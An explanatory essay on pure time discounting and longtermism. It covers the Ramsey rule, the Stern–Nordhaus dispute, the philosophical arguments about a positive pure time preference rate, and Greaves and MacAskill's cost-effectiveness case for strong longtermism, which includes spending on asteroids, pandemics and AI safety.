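# Pure time discounting and the philosophical foundations of longtermism

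## What a discount rate is and what longtermism claims

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Whether it holds depends partly on how much a benefit in 1,000 years should count compared with the same benefit today. Governments face shorter versions of this question when they decide whether to pay now for a flood barrier, or for a cut in greenhouse gas emissions that will mostly help people not yet born. They usually use a social discount rate, the yearly rate at which a public decision-maker lowers the value of future costs and benefits. The rate determines a discount factor for each date, which is the weight a benefit at that date receives relative to the same benefit now. At 3 per cent a year, a benefit one year away has a factor of 1/1.03, or about 0.97, and each further year divides the factor by 1.03 again.

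Much of the disagreement over discounting comes from an ambiguity in the word "benefit". *Discounting the Future*, by the philosopher Broome (1994), observed that economists typically discount commodities, which are things people buy or would pay for, such as wine, labour or street lighting, while philosophers who object to discounting are thinking of people's well-being. Broome argued that there are sound reasons to count most future commodities for less, and that a person can accept those reasons and still give future well-being its full weight. Pure time preference means giving well-being less weight only because it comes later. Economists write its yearly rate as δ (delta), and it is the part of the discount rate that matters most to longtermism.

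### The Ramsey rule

The standard formula for the discount rate goes back to a 1928 paper on saving by the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the social discount rate on consumption, δ is the rate of pure time preference, g is the yearly growth rate of consumption per person, and η (eta) measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people grow richer. If η is 1, an extra pound does half as much good for someone who consumes twice as much, and if η is 2, it does a quarter as much.

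In the literature survey *Discounting for climate change*, the philosopher Greaves derives the rule from a simple trade. Society gives up k units of consumption now to gain one unit in t years, and an imagined planner wants to know the largest k worth giving up. The future unit goes to people whose consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gt), so with a constant η it produces only e^(−ηgt) times as much welfare as a unit today. The planner then multiplies that welfare by e^(−δt) because it comes late. The largest acceptable k is the product of e^(−ηgt) and e^(−δt), which is e^(−(δ + ηg)t), the discount factor for a constant rate of δ + ηg.

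The model treats everyone alive at a given time as equally rich, a simplification that Greaves calls "far from innocuous". Many of the people climate policy would protect live in poor countries, and some of them may be poorer than the people who pay for it now, even after the world has grown richer on average for a century.

The best-known dispute over the inputs began in 2006, when the economist Nicholas Stern advised the British government, in a review he led, that the world needed deep and immediate cuts in emissions. Stern set δ at 0.1 per cent, η at 1 and g at 1.3 per cent, so that r = 0.1 + 1 × 1.3 = 1.4 per cent. William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who built the climate-economy model DICE, set δ at 1.5 per cent and η at 2 in the version he used to answer Stern in 2007. With growth of 2 per cent a year, the rule gives r = 1.5 + 2 × 2 = 5.5 per cent. (Greaves lists a δ of 1 per cent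 and an r of 5 per cent for Nordhaus's book of 2008.) To prevent £1,000 of damage in a century, it is worth paying about £250 today at Stern's rate and less than £5 at Nordhaus's.

Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, blamed the low δ for the review's conclusions. (Nordhaus calls δ "the social discount rate", a name other economists give to r.) In one of the review's scenarios, climate change costs less than 1 per cent of world output in 2050, 2.9 per cent in 2100 and 13.8 per cent in 2200. The review converted this path into an average loss of 14.4 per cent a year, starting now. The average is so high because, with so little discounting, losses in distant centuries dominate it.

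Yet the difference in δ accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two rates above, and the difference in ηg accounts for the rest. Nordhaus chooses δ and η together so that the model reproduces the returns investors actually earn, which means a lower η requires a higher δ. With growth of 2 per cent and an η of 1, for example, he would need a δ of 3.5 per cent to reach 5.5 per cent.

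Barrage and Nordhaus changed the discount rates again when they revised DICE in 2023, in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*. Estimates of climate damage remain very sensitive to δ. In a regression in *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon* (2025), one more percentage point of pure time preference lowers the estimated damage from emissions by $112 per tonne of carbon.

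### What δ does over long periods

The discount factor after t years is 1/(1 + δ)^t. After ten years it is 0.99 if δ is 0.1 per cent and 0.91 if δ is 1 per cent, so the choice between these rates hardly matters over a decade. Over centuries it matters a great deal, because the ratio between the two factors grows exponentially with t.

| δ per year | After 100 years | After 500 years | After 1,000 years |
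|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 1% | 0.37 | 1/145 | 1/21,000 |
| 1.5% | 0.23 | 1/1,700 | 1/2.9 million |
| 2% | 0.14 | 1/20,000 | 1/400 million |

At a pure discount rate of 1 per cent a year, saving one life today counts for as much as saving about 21,000 lives a thousand years from now. At 0.1 per cent, it counts for as much as saving fewer than three.

If welfare stayed at its present level forever, the discount factor at a given date would also equal the share of the total weight that lies from that date onwards. With δ at 1 per cent, everything after the first century would carry 37 per cent of the weight, and everything after the first thousand years about 1/21,000 of it. The entire future would count for as much as about 101 years at full weight. At that rate, an outcome 1,000 years away could dominate a decision only if the welfare at stake were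 tens of thousands of times larger than anything at stake now.

### Reasons to discount when δ is zero

A planner who sets δ at zero still has reasons to discount. The most familiar is that future people will probably be richer, which ηg measures. This term accounts for 1.3 percentage points of Stern's 1.4 per cent discount rate. It is a reason to discount consumption but not welfare, because an extra pound does less good for a richer person, while a year free of pain is worth no less to her. If people instead become poorer, g is negative, and extra consumption in the future counts for more than the same amount today.

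The wealth term also cannot justify much discounting over the spans that interest longtermists, at least not at a constant rate. Growth of 2 per cent a year for 1,000 years would multiply consumption per person by about 400 million, which is implausible. Anyone who wants to discount a benefit in the year 3000 at the same annual rate as a benefit in 2050 needs another reason.

Another reason is the return on capital. At 5 per cent a year, £7.60 invested today becomes £1,000 in a century. A project that costs £50 now and delivers £1,000 of benefits in a century returns only about 3 per cent a year, so people living then would be better off if the £50 were invested at 5 per cent instead. Greaves treats this argument as separate from the Ramsey rule because they involve different comparisons. The Ramsey rule is used to compare a project with consuming the money now, and at Stern's rate of 1.4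 per cent the £50 project is worthwhile. The return on capital is used to compare the project with society's other possible investments, some of which are better. Both conclusions can be right if society is saving too little. The return on capital helps determine the cheapest way to benefit people in the next century, but neither conclusion implies that their welfare matters less than ours.

Humanity might also die out before the benefit arrives. If the yearly probability of this is a constant p, the chance that people still exist after t years is (1 − p)^t, and the planner should multiply any benefit at that date by this chance. If p is 0.1 per cent, the chance is 0.90 after 100 years and 0.37 after 1,000, the same figures as in the table's row for a δ of 0.1 per cent. In continuous time the match is exact, because a pure rate of δ and an extinction risk of p together give a factor of e^(−(δ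 + p)t). The two rates add up, and nobody could tell from the total how much came from each.

Beard and Kaczmarek point out in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* that Stern's δ of 0.1 per cent consists entirely of an assumed background risk of human extinction. In the strict sense, Stern's pure time preference is therefore zero. HM Treasury's *Social Discount Rates for Cost Benefit Analysis* splits the discount rate on welfare into one component for pure time preference and another for catastrophic risk. Stern's figure implies a chance of extinction of almost 10 per cent per century, and Nordhaus described the figure as "only vaguely justified by extinction estimates".

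Although p and δ enter the sum in the same way, p is an estimate of what will happen and δ is a judgement about what welfare is worth. Evidence can show that an estimate of p was too high. The risk can also vary from century to century, in which case no constant rate can represent it. People can also change the risk, so Beard and Kaczmarek include in the discount rate only the background risk, which does not depend on the choice under consideration. If a policy would lower the probability of extinction this year by a tenth of a percentage point, its benefit is one-thousandth of all the welfare that the future would otherwise be expected to hold. A planner who had already fixed the extinction risk as part of the discount rate would not count this benefit.

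The philosopher Derek Parfit preferred to leave even the background risk out of the discount rate and count it directly when estimating what a policy is likely to achieve. Beard and Kaczmarek regard this as partly a dispute about words, since both methods multiply the same benefits by the same probabilities. But Parfit's method lets readers see which part of the total is a forecast.

### Weak and strong longtermism

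The case for longtermism starts from the number of people who could live in the future. Effective Thesis' *Longtermism*, a guide for students looking for a research topic, cites a calculation by the website Our World in Data. If humanity lasts as long as a typical mammalian species, about a million years, it has some 800,000 years left. With a stable population of 11 billion and an average lifespan of 88 years, 125 million people would be born each year, and 100 trillion over the whole period.

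If each birth is discounted according to its date, then at a δ of 1 per cent the 100 trillion people count for about 12.6 billion, roughly as many as will be born in the next hundred years. At 0.1 per cent they count for about 125 billion. A constant extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year would also reduce the expected number of people to about 125 billion, even if every one of them counts in full.

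Weak longtermism holds that improving the far future is a key moral priority, though there may be others, such as relieving poverty today. Strong longtermism holds that far-future effects are the most important feature of our most important decisions. Philosophers have defined the far future as starting 100 or 1,000 years from now. Under either form of longtermism, people could improve the far future by preventing extinction, or by building a political institution that made life somewhat better for a very long time, if such an institution could be made to last.

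Nobody knows what an action will do in several centuries, so longtermists usually compare actions by their expected value, which is the average of an action's possible values, weighted by their probabilities. A programme that is certain to save 1,000 lives has an expected value of 1,000 lives. One with a 1 per cent chance of saving a million has an expected value of 10,000, so it ranks higher, although it will most likely save nobody.

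Ranking actions in this way answers the axiological question of which is better, but leaves open the deontic question of what anyone ought to do. Greaves's survey describes how moral theories connect the two. Maximising consequentialists hold that people must always bring about the best outcome they can. Others think that a parent may spend money on a holiday for her child even if a charity would do more good with it, or that someone who has promised the money to a friend must keep the promise. A person with either of these views could accept that the best use of a budget is the one that most improves the far future, but deny that its owner must spend it that way. Longtermism therefore comes in an axiological and a deontic version, and the deontic one needs additional premises about duty.

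Both versions depend on the future being large in expectation and on some present actions having lasting effects. They also depend on distant welfare not being heavily discounted, as it is at a δ of 1 per cent. The *Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024) of the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford institute that closed in July 2025, still lists the correct view of pure time preference as an open question. Effective Thesis offers students related questions from an earlier agenda of the institute, including which social discount rate to adopt when informed people continue to disagree about it.

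## Arguments for and against pure time preference

Most philosophers who have written about pure time preference think that δ should be zero. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, lists more than twenty of them before defending the opposite view. Economists are more divided, and they originated most of the arguments for a positive rate.

### The impartiality argument

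The case for zero has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If the same amount of welfare counts for less in one person's life than in another's, some morally relevant difference between the two people must explain why.
2. The date at which a person lives is not in itself a morally relevant difference.
3. The same amount of welfare therefore counts equally whenever it occurs.

The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick held that the time at which someone lives "cannot affect the value of his happiness from a universal point of view". Frank Ramsey, in his 1928 paper, called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to "weakness of the imagination", although he also told friends in Cambridge that everything would die one day but that the discounted present value of this was almost nothing. *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?* (Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern,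 2018) quotes both Sidgwick and Ramsey's 1928 paper. It points out that at a pure time discount rate (δ) of 2 per cent, a life that begins in 35 years counts for half as much as an identical life that begins now, which it regards as discrimination by date of birth.

The argument does not depend on utilitarianism, although Nordhaus traced Stern's low δ to the "British utilitarian tradition". John Rawls, the best-known twentieth-century critic of utilitarianism, also found no grounds for pure time preference. The political philosopher Simon Caney, another critic, defends the second premise by observing that being born later does not make people less deserving or their needs less pressing.

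Mogensen (2019), in *'The only ethical argument for positive δ'?*, replies that this leaves out an important kind of reason, which philosophers call agent-relative. A man may care more about his wife than about strangers without believing that strangers have a lower moral status. His relationship to her justifies the difference, and other people have no reason to share it. If people alive now have agent-relative reasons to favour those born soon, they could discount later welfare and still agree with Sidgwick about its value from a universal point of view. Kelleher (2017), in *Pure Time Preference in Intertemporal Welfare Economics*, similarly argues that economists need not accept a commitment that philosophers have ascribed to them, and concludes that pure time preference might be defensible in some circumstances.

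### Probability, growth and public opinion

In "Against the Social Discount Rate" (1992), the economist Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit argued that most defenders of pure time preference are really concerned with some other factor that tends to change over time. Parfit had already objected that using a discount rate as a stand-in for such a factor misrepresents the moral reasoning and leads to mistakes whenever the factor does not change at the assumed rate.

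Uncertainty, for example, often increases with distance in time, but not by a fixed percentage each year. Nobody can forecast an election fifty years away, but physicists can calculate how radioactive a store of nuclear waste will be in 5,000 years. A planner who multiplies each effect by its own probability will handle both cases correctly, while one who uses δ to account for uncertainty will give the waste far too little weight. Using δ to account for growth has the same problem, since some of the people affected may turn out to be poor.

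People also defend discounting on the grounds that they can invest benefits that arrive early. Parfit's counterexample is an airport whose construction would destroy a stretch of beautiful countryside, which people would then be unable to enjoy in any later year. They could not have invested one year's enjoyment to have more of it thirty years later, so the return on capital gives no reason to give later losses less weight.

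Another defence appeals to democracy. If most citizens care less about the distant future, perhaps their government should too. Cowen and Parfit replied that this argument concerns whether a government may override its citizens, not whether the citizens are right. A voter therefore can't use it to decide how much weight to give future people. Chichilnisky and colleagues add that we can learn little about ethics from people's impatience in their own lives. Someone who takes a holiday this year instead of a better one next year gives up only her own pleasure.

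### Excessive sacrifice

The economist Kenneth Arrow found it reasonable to require equal treatment of all generations, but thought the living would have to give up too much. Suppose one generation can make an investment that pays a return every year forever. Without discounting, the total return is infinite, however small the yearly payment. So unless that generation already invests its entire income, it would do better to invest more.

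Less extreme assumptions still lead to very high savings. In a simple growth model, capital earns a constant return r and people save a share s of their income, so consumption grows at rate g = sr. With δ at zero, the Ramsey rule requires r = ηg. Substituting sr for g gives s = 1/η. If η is 1.5, people should save two-thirds of their income, which Arrow described as an "incredible and unacceptable strain". Greaves thinks this objection has more force than the familiar complaint that utilitarianism requires the rich to give most of their wealth to the poor, because savers would be giving to people who will be richer than they are.

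However, a small positive δ does not lower the optimal savings rate very much. The rate becomes (1 − δ/r)/η. With r at 5 per cent and η at 1.5, raising δ from zero to 1 per cent only lowers savings from 67 to 53 per cent of income, and lowering them to 25 per cent requires a δ of about 3 per cent. A higher η has a larger effect. Greaves cites an estimate of between 2 and 4 from people's insurance choices, which implies savings of 25 to 50 per cent with no pure time preference. Some economists have responded to Arrow by raising η. Others assume faster technical progress, which makes later generations richer even if nobody saves for them.

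Cowen and Parfit gave a more basic reply, that a limit on how much people must sacrifice is a limit on their duties, not a reason to value others' welfare less. A mother may put her own child first without believing that other children's welfare is worth less. Discounting also affects choices that require no extra sacrifice from the present generation. Suppose a government can save either one life in 2200 or two lives in 2300 for the same money. At a δ of 1 per cent it should save the one, because the two later lives together count for only 0.74 as much. That choice spares nobody alive today any sacrifice, so a concern about present sacrifice cannot justify it.

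A defender of δ could answer that the discounted total is meant only to guide what people should do, not to measure overall value. Greaves reports that critics would rather keep an impartial measure of value and add a separate principle that allows people to favour themselves. The example of the two dates supports the critics, since that principle would apply only where the living make a sacrifice.

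### Infinite streams of welfare

Arrow thought another argument for discounting was stronger than the one from sacrifice. If generations follow one another forever, adding up their welfare may not produce a usable total. A future with welfare of 1 every year and a future with welfare of 2 every year both have infinite totals, although the second is plainly better. If each year counts 99% as much as the one before, the totals are 100 and 200.

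In the 1960s the economists Tjalling Koopmans and Peter Diamond showed that the difficulty goes beyond simple addition. They studied rankings of infinite streams, in which each generation has one level of welfare. Four conditions on such a ranking seem reasonable:

- Completeness: for any two streams, either one is better or they are equally good.
- Sensitivity: a stream is better than another if it is better for at least one generation and worse for none.
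- Continuity: very small changes to the streams do not cause sudden jumps in the ranking.
- Equal treatment: if two generations exchange their levels of welfare, the stream remains equally good.

No ranking can satisfy all four. The conflict is easiest to see with a demanding form of continuity. Take a stream in which one generation has a welfare level of 1 and all the others have 0. By equal treatment, we can move the 1 from the first generation to the second, then to the third, and so on without end, and each new stream is as good as the last. Every generation eventually has 0 and keeps it, so the streams approach one in which everybody has 0. That stream must be as good as the ones leading up to it by continuity, but worse by sensitivity. Koopmans and Diamond used weaker forms of continuity, which require longer proofs.

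Anyone who keeps the first three conditions has to give up equal treatment, usually by discounting. But the other conditions are open to question too. Greaves notes that the economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson found a complete, impartial ranking in 1980 by changing the form of continuity. Under the "overtaking" rule, one stream is better than another if its running total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. This rule treats generations equally but gives up completeness, because it cannot rank two streams if the lead keeps changing between them.

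Koopmans himself expressed "an ethical preference for neutrality" between generations. He had set out to describe the impatience of a single consumer, and Chichilnisky and colleagues doubt that he meant his theorem as a guide to public policy.

They avoid the conflict by taking extinction into account. They assume that the expected number of people who will ever live is finite and that there is a limit, B, to how good or bad a life can be. A possible person with a 10 per cent chance of existing can then change expected total welfare by at most 0.1 × B. Adding up every possible person's chance of existing gives the expected population, so the expected total can be no larger than B times that number. Since this total is finite, pure time preference is unnecessary, and only Stern's discount for the risk of extinction remains.

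Even if humanity is certain to die out eventually, the expected number of future people can be infinite. With an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year and constant annual births, the expected number is finite. If annual births grew by 1 per cent a year for as long as humanity survived, it would be infinite, because growth would outpace the risk.

Even someone who rejects these assumptions needs very little discounting to make the totals finite. The economist Partha Dasgupta pointed out that any positive rate is enough, and Greaves gives the example of δ = 10<sup>−100</sup> per cent a year. At that rate, welfare a trillion years from now would count for almost exactly as much as welfare today. The theorems therefore do not support a δ of 1 per cent.

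### Partiality towards nearer generations

Mogensen takes his title from Stern, who described partiality as the one ethical argument for a positive δ with "some traction". The next generation consists of our children, nephews and nieces, and most people think we may, and to some extent must, care more about them than about strangers. Our ties to grandchildren are weaker, and those to great-grandchildren weaker still, so perhaps we may give each generation less weight than the one before. Mogensen calls this discounting for kinship.

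Parfit raised two objections to using such ties to justify a standard discount rate. One was that special relationships make no difference when an action would inflict grave harm. Mogensen finds this hard to believe. Many people think it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but the reasons against doing so are much stronger if that person is your own child.

Parfit's other objection was that the rate could not stay constant. Kinship adds to what we owe any stranger, so even our most distant descendants should never count for less than a stranger alive today. Mogensen accepts this and shows how tightly it limits discounting. At a constant δ of 1.5 per cent, one person alive now would count for as much as 1,710 people in 500 years. If we accepted that ratio, we would also have to favour one of our own over 1,710 living strangers, which he considers "an excessive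 degree of clan loyalty".

A falling discount rate may lead people to make plans that their successors will want to reverse. Economists often treat this as irrational, but Mogensen argues that a society is not like a single person who changes her mind, because later generations are different people with their own children to favour.

Kinship also seems too personal a basis for public policy. It gives a Norwegian with no relatives in Bangladesh no reason to favour Bangladeshis alive now over those born in 2200. Mogensen answers that humanity as a whole may have reasons that its members lack individually. He imagines two parents who can save two of three drowning people, but only by acting together. The three are the first parent's son, the second parent's daughter, and a stranger to both. Neither parent alone has a reason to prefer saving both children to saving her own child and the stranger,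 but together they have most reason to save both children. In the same way, everyone alive today might together have a reason to favour the next generation.

This is the least secure step in the argument. Mogensen admits that a parent's reason does not automatically become the group's, because the group is nobody's parent, and he leaves the correct account for later work. Even if the argument succeeds, it justifies much less discounting than a constant rate would. He suggests that the discount factor should never fall below 1/500. The 100 trillion future people in Our World in Data's calculation would then count for as much as at least 200 billion present people, compared with 12.6 billion at a constant δ of 1 per cent. Mogensen concludes that the living might still be obliged to make very large sacrifices for the far future.

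Lloyd defends the bolder claim that closeness in time always strengthens some duties, with or without family ties. He describes a person who will never leave a military bunker and can disarm only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the other will kill 6,000 people in seventy years. Many of the people Lloyd has discussed the case with would save the 5,000. A constant δ of about 0.26 per cent a year would make the two options equal, so their answer requires only a small discount. Some of them may also have been thinking that somebody could evacuate the second missile's target within the seventy years.

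Lloyd bases his explanation of why time should matter on the events that a person can still influence. The person in the bunker and someone alive next week could both affect almost all the same events, including many that will be over in seventy years. Lloyd compares this shared responsibility to friendship or common nationality, which many philosophers think can create special obligations. His account also offers an answer to the philosopher Gregory Kavka, who asked why location in time should affect a person's claim to aid when location in space does not. The person in the bunker shares the same amount of the future with any two people he could save at the same future date, however far away they live.

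Lloyd has not found a general way to measure this overlap, which is a serious problem. If the future has no end, two people seventy years apart share all of it except the first seventy years. It is not obvious why such a small difference should affect whom we save. The argument also applies only to beings who can have duties, so it gives no reason to favour animals alive now over animals born later.

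Like Mogensen, Lloyd thinks the discount factor must stay above some minimum. Under any constant positive rate, there is a date far enough away that saving one person today would take priority over saving a billion people then, which he finds extremely implausible. Lloyd illustrates why the level of this minimum matters with a donor who could spend $3,500 either to save one person from malaria or to reduce the risk of extinction, which on an optimistic estimate would add 500 lives to the expected future. If the minimum is somewhat below 1/500, the duty to save the person with malaria is stronger. Lloyd thinks the minimum may well be that low, while Mogensen suggests a minimum of exactly 1/500.

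### What experts and the public believe

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord wrote in 2020 that philosophers are "nearly unanimous in rejecting" a positive δ for society. Economists are more divided. Broome guessed in 1994 that more of them disapproved of pure discounting than approved of it, but when Moritz Drupp and colleagues surveyed specialists in discounting for a 2018 paper, only 38 per cent agreed that δ should be zero. That figure doesn't show how high a rate the others would choose, which matters more to longtermism than whether δ is exactly zero.

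Public opinion on the value of future lives depends on how the question is asked. In a 2003 survey by the psychologist Shane Frederick, 64 per cent of respondents thought that a death from pollution in 100 years was as bad as one next year. When Frederick asked how many lives a programme would have to save in 100 years to be as good as saving 100 lives now, the median answer was 324, which implies a δ of about 1.2 per cent. Lloyd sees no contradiction, because people may think that two deaths are equally bad and still feel a stronger duty to prevent the earlier one. Frederick was more cautious about the second result, because the question may have led respondents to think that future lives should count for less, and they may have doubted that the programme would still work a century later.

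### Uncertainty about δ

Someone who cannot decide between two values of δ might take an average. Suppose she gives values of zero and 1 per cent a 50 per cent probability each. For a benefit in 1,000 years, the discount factors are 1 and about 1/21,000, so the expected factor is just over 0.5. If she averaged the rates instead, she would use 0.5 per cent a year and get a factor of about 1/150. To calculate an expected value, she should average the factors, because she multiplies the benefit by them.

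The lower rate matters more over longer periods. The constant rate that matches her expected discount factor falls from 0.49 per cent over ten years to 0.38 per cent over a century and 0.07 per cent over 1,000 years. Even if she were 99 per cent confident in the higher rate, her expected factor at 1,000 years would be about 0.01, roughly 200 times what it would be if she were certain of it.

The economist Martin Weitzman used similar mathematics to argue that uncertainty makes the effective discount rate fall over time. His argument concerned future interest rates, which are a matter of fact, whereas it is unclear how to put the values of different moral views on a common scale. The calculation above assumes that welfare today is worth the same on both views. We could equally assume that welfare in 1,000 years is worth 1 on both. Welfare today would then be worth 1 on one view and 21,000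 on the other, or about 10,500 on average, and the discount factor would be 1/10,500 instead of 0.5. Neither view requires us to hold the value of present welfare fixed, though doing so seems natural because the present is when people decide.

For this reason, some philosophers would act on whichever moral view they find most probable, but this gives no answer when the top views are equally probable. Others would give each view a fixed share of influence, however large the stakes it implies. Still others deny that uncertainty about morality changes what a person ought to do.

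Averaging makes even less sense if the argument for a positive δ is based on partiality. Mogensen thinks people must favour their nearer descendants to some degree and are permitted to favour them much more. A person who is permitted to give later welfare a lower weight is also free not to, so the lower weight is not a competing estimate of what that welfare is worth.

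## Greaves and MacAskill's argument for strong longtermism

The best-known argument for strong longtermism compares how much good a sum of money can do for people in the next hundred years with how much it can do for everyone who lives later. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) estimate both and conclude that the second is far larger. Their cost estimates date from 2021. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) included a version of the paper in *Essays on Longtermism*, a collection by supporters and critics of the view.

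### The two clauses and the benefit ratio

Greaves and MacAskill's axiological thesis concerns "the most important decision situations facing agents today". They have in mind a society deciding how to spend money on any cause it likes, a philanthropist with the same choice, and a person choosing a career. In these situations, they claim:

- (i) Any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future.
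- (ii) Any option that is close to the best overall does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

Greaves and MacAskill take the far future to start about 100 years from now. They define a benefit as an improvement over wasting the money, judged by what people know when they decide, usually as an expected value.

Both clauses follow from a claim about the "benefit ratio": the largest far-future benefit people can achieve without doing net harm in the near future is many times the largest near-future benefit they can achieve. Suppose these benefits are 100 units and 1 unit. The best option overall is then worth at least 100, and any option within 10 per cent of the best is worth at least 90. At most 1 of those 90 units can come from the near future, so at least 89 come from the far future, which gives clause (ii). For clause (i), Greaves and MacAskill set aside options that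 do net harm in the near future. The remaining options can do at most 100 units of good for the far future, and 89 is close to that.

Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets as their benchmark for the near future. These save a life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. A more speculative intervention might do better, but they think even a much higher figure would leave the argument largely intact. They leave out campaigns against factory farming because these would require comparing the welfare of humans and other animals.

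### The number of future people

Greaves and MacAskill use several future population scenarios from the researcher Toby Newberry. In the smallest, humanity stays on Earth and 10<sup>10</sup> people live in each century for 10<sup>4</sup> centuries, for a total of 10<sup>14</sup> people, the same 100 trillion as in Our World in Data's calculation. The total rises to 10<sup>27</sup> if humanity spreads through the solar system, 10<sup>36</sup> if it settles the Milky Way, and 10<sup>45</sup> if conscious digital beings live throughout the galaxy.

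The largest scenarios dominate the expected number of future people, even for someone who thinks them very unlikely. A 50 per cent chance that humanity dies out at once only halves the expected number, while a 0.01 per cent chance of settling the Milky Way adds 10<sup>32</sup> people to it. Greaves and MacAskill therefore think any reasonable estimate is at least 10<sup>24</sup>, which is their main estimate. But they sympathise with readers who don't want tiny probabilities of space settlement to decide the matter, so they add a low estimate of 10<sup>18</sup> and a restricted estimate of 10<sup>14</sup>. Someone who gave the solar-system scenario a probability of one in a billion would reach the low estimate. The restricted estimate excludes space settlement and digital minds, but is still based on humanity lasting about a million years.

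### What $100 can do

Greaves and MacAskill begin their asteroid estimate with NASA's Spaceguard Survey, which by 2012 had spent $71 million and tracked over 90 per cent of the nearby asteroids at least 1 km wide. They assume that the impact of a 10 km asteroid would have a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction, and that advance warning would reduce this chance by a twentieth. Further searching would achieve less, because astronomers have already found most of the large asteroids. The chance that one of the remaining 10 km asteroids will hit the Earth in the next century is about 1 in 150 million, and finding them all would cost up to $1.2 billion. Multiplying that chance by 1 per cent and then by a twentieth gives the reduction in extinction risk from finding them all, which is about 1 in 300 billion.

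The pandemic estimate uses figures from Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who calculated the risk of an extinction-level pandemic this century in three ways and got results ranging from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. Greaves and MacAskill drop the method that gives the highest risk and take the geometric mean of the other two, about 1 in 22,000. They assume that spending $250 billion on health systems would reduce this risk by 1 per cent.

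The third case is work to reduce the risks from artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities in almost every domain. This work includes technical research on AI safety and policy work on cooperation between countries and companies. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledged that they had no hard quantitative evidence, so their figures, which date from 2021, are assumptions. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction at 0.1 per cent or more over the coming century, well below the median of 5 per cent in a survey of 352 AI researchers. They assumed that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent 1 per cent of these catastrophes. Together, these assumptions imply that $1 billion lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000.

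Multiplying each reduction in risk by the expected number of future people gives the following results, in lives saved per $100:

| Use of the money | Main estimate (10<sup>24</sup>) | Low estimate (10<sup>18</sup>) | Restricted estimate (10<sup>14</sup>) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Spaceguard Survey, to 2012 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Further asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
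| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

All the long-term projects beat bednets on the main and low estimates. On the restricted estimate, further asteroid detection does far worse than bednets. Pandemic preparedness falls just short, but would beat bednets if it cost half as much, which is possible because $250 billion is at the top of the expected range. The Spaceguard Survey did twice as well as bednets, but that work is already done. AI safety is the only current option that beats bednets on this estimate, by a factor of 4,000, though it has the weakest evidence of the three.

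More sceptical assumptions could reverse even this result. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 0.001 per cent and $1 billion prevented only 0.001 per cent of such catastrophes, $100 would save 0.001 lives on the restricted estimate. Greaves and MacAskill consider that combination unreasonable, but they acknowledge that the issue is contentious.

Their estimate also depends on how little was being spent on AI risk. In 2020 the only major foundation with AI risk as a key focus was spending less than $30 million a year on it. Greaves and MacAskill were not sure that strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent 10 per cent of its income on the best long-term projects. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney distinguish the minimal longtermism that the standard arguments establish from a more expansive kind, and leave open which is more plausible.

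Someone who rejects all these examples still has to consider funding research into better ones, or a fund that saves money until a good opportunity appears. Greaves and MacAskill think a lack of opportunities could make the benefit ratio fail only if it were nearly certain that no good ones will ever appear. However, a fund might not last long enough or keep to its founders' intentions. Greaves and MacAskill treat a 2 per cent yearly risk of failure as pessimistic, but at that rate a fund has only about a one in eight chance of lasting a century.

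### The argument with a positive δ

All the figures in the table assume that δ is zero. Greaves and MacAskill call this assumption "near-essential" and concede that the argument would fail with even a modest positive rate. They defend it mainly by citing broad agreement among philosophers.

A pure time discount rate (δ) of 1 per cent greatly reduces the value of the future under the restricted estimate. Each century of delay multiplies the weight of a life by 0.37. If we date each century's 10 billion lives to its first year, the first century of the far future counts for 3.7 billion present lives, the next for 1.4 billion and the one after that for 0.5 billion. All 10,000 centuries total about 5.9 billion, which is 17,000 times less than the undiscounted total. The AI figure falls from 100 lives per $100 to about 0.006, a quarter of what bednets achieve. Spreading the births evenly over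 each century lowers it further, to about 0.004.

At a δ of 0.1 per cent, the AI figure is about 0.095, still higher than the figure for bednets. The two are equal at about 0.3 per cent. A rate just above that would hardly affect a decision about the next decade, but it reverses the result on the restricted estimate.

Larger future populations help the longtermist case only if they arrive soon. Suppose humanity is certain to reach the solar-system scenario's 10<sup>19</sup> lives a century, but only after 5,000 years. At a δ of 1 per cent, all those lives together count for less than one life today. For the AI case to beat bednets again, the expansion would have to happen within about 2,000 years.

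Discounting based on partiality weakens the argument less, because the weight it gives to future lives has a minimum. If no future life counts for less than 1/500 of a present one, as Mogensen suggests, spending on AI safety still saves the equivalent of at least 0.2 present lives per $100 on the restricted estimate. The minimum would have to be below 1/4,000 for spending on bednets to do more good.

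### Population ethics

The calculation also assumes total utilitarianism, on which an outcome is better the more welfare it contains. On this view, extinction is terrible mainly because it prevents so many good lives. Many philosophers instead hold the "person-affecting" view that, roughly, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. People who never exist are not worse off for it, so on this view the 10<sup>14</sup> missing lives would not make extinction any worse. Extinction would still be very bad for anyone it killed, but preventing pandemics and asteroid impacts would lose almost all its far-future benefits.

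This is why Greaves and MacAskill turn to futures that contain a large population whatever we do. A dictator with control of a superintelligent AI might hold power for as long as civilisation lasts. An AI that displaced humanity might fill the galaxy with conscious digital beings, whose lives could go well or badly. Work that makes such futures less likely or less bad improves the lives of future people or other beings, without having to increase the number of lives. It would be worth doing even if the average future life were so bad that the survival of civilisation was undesirable.

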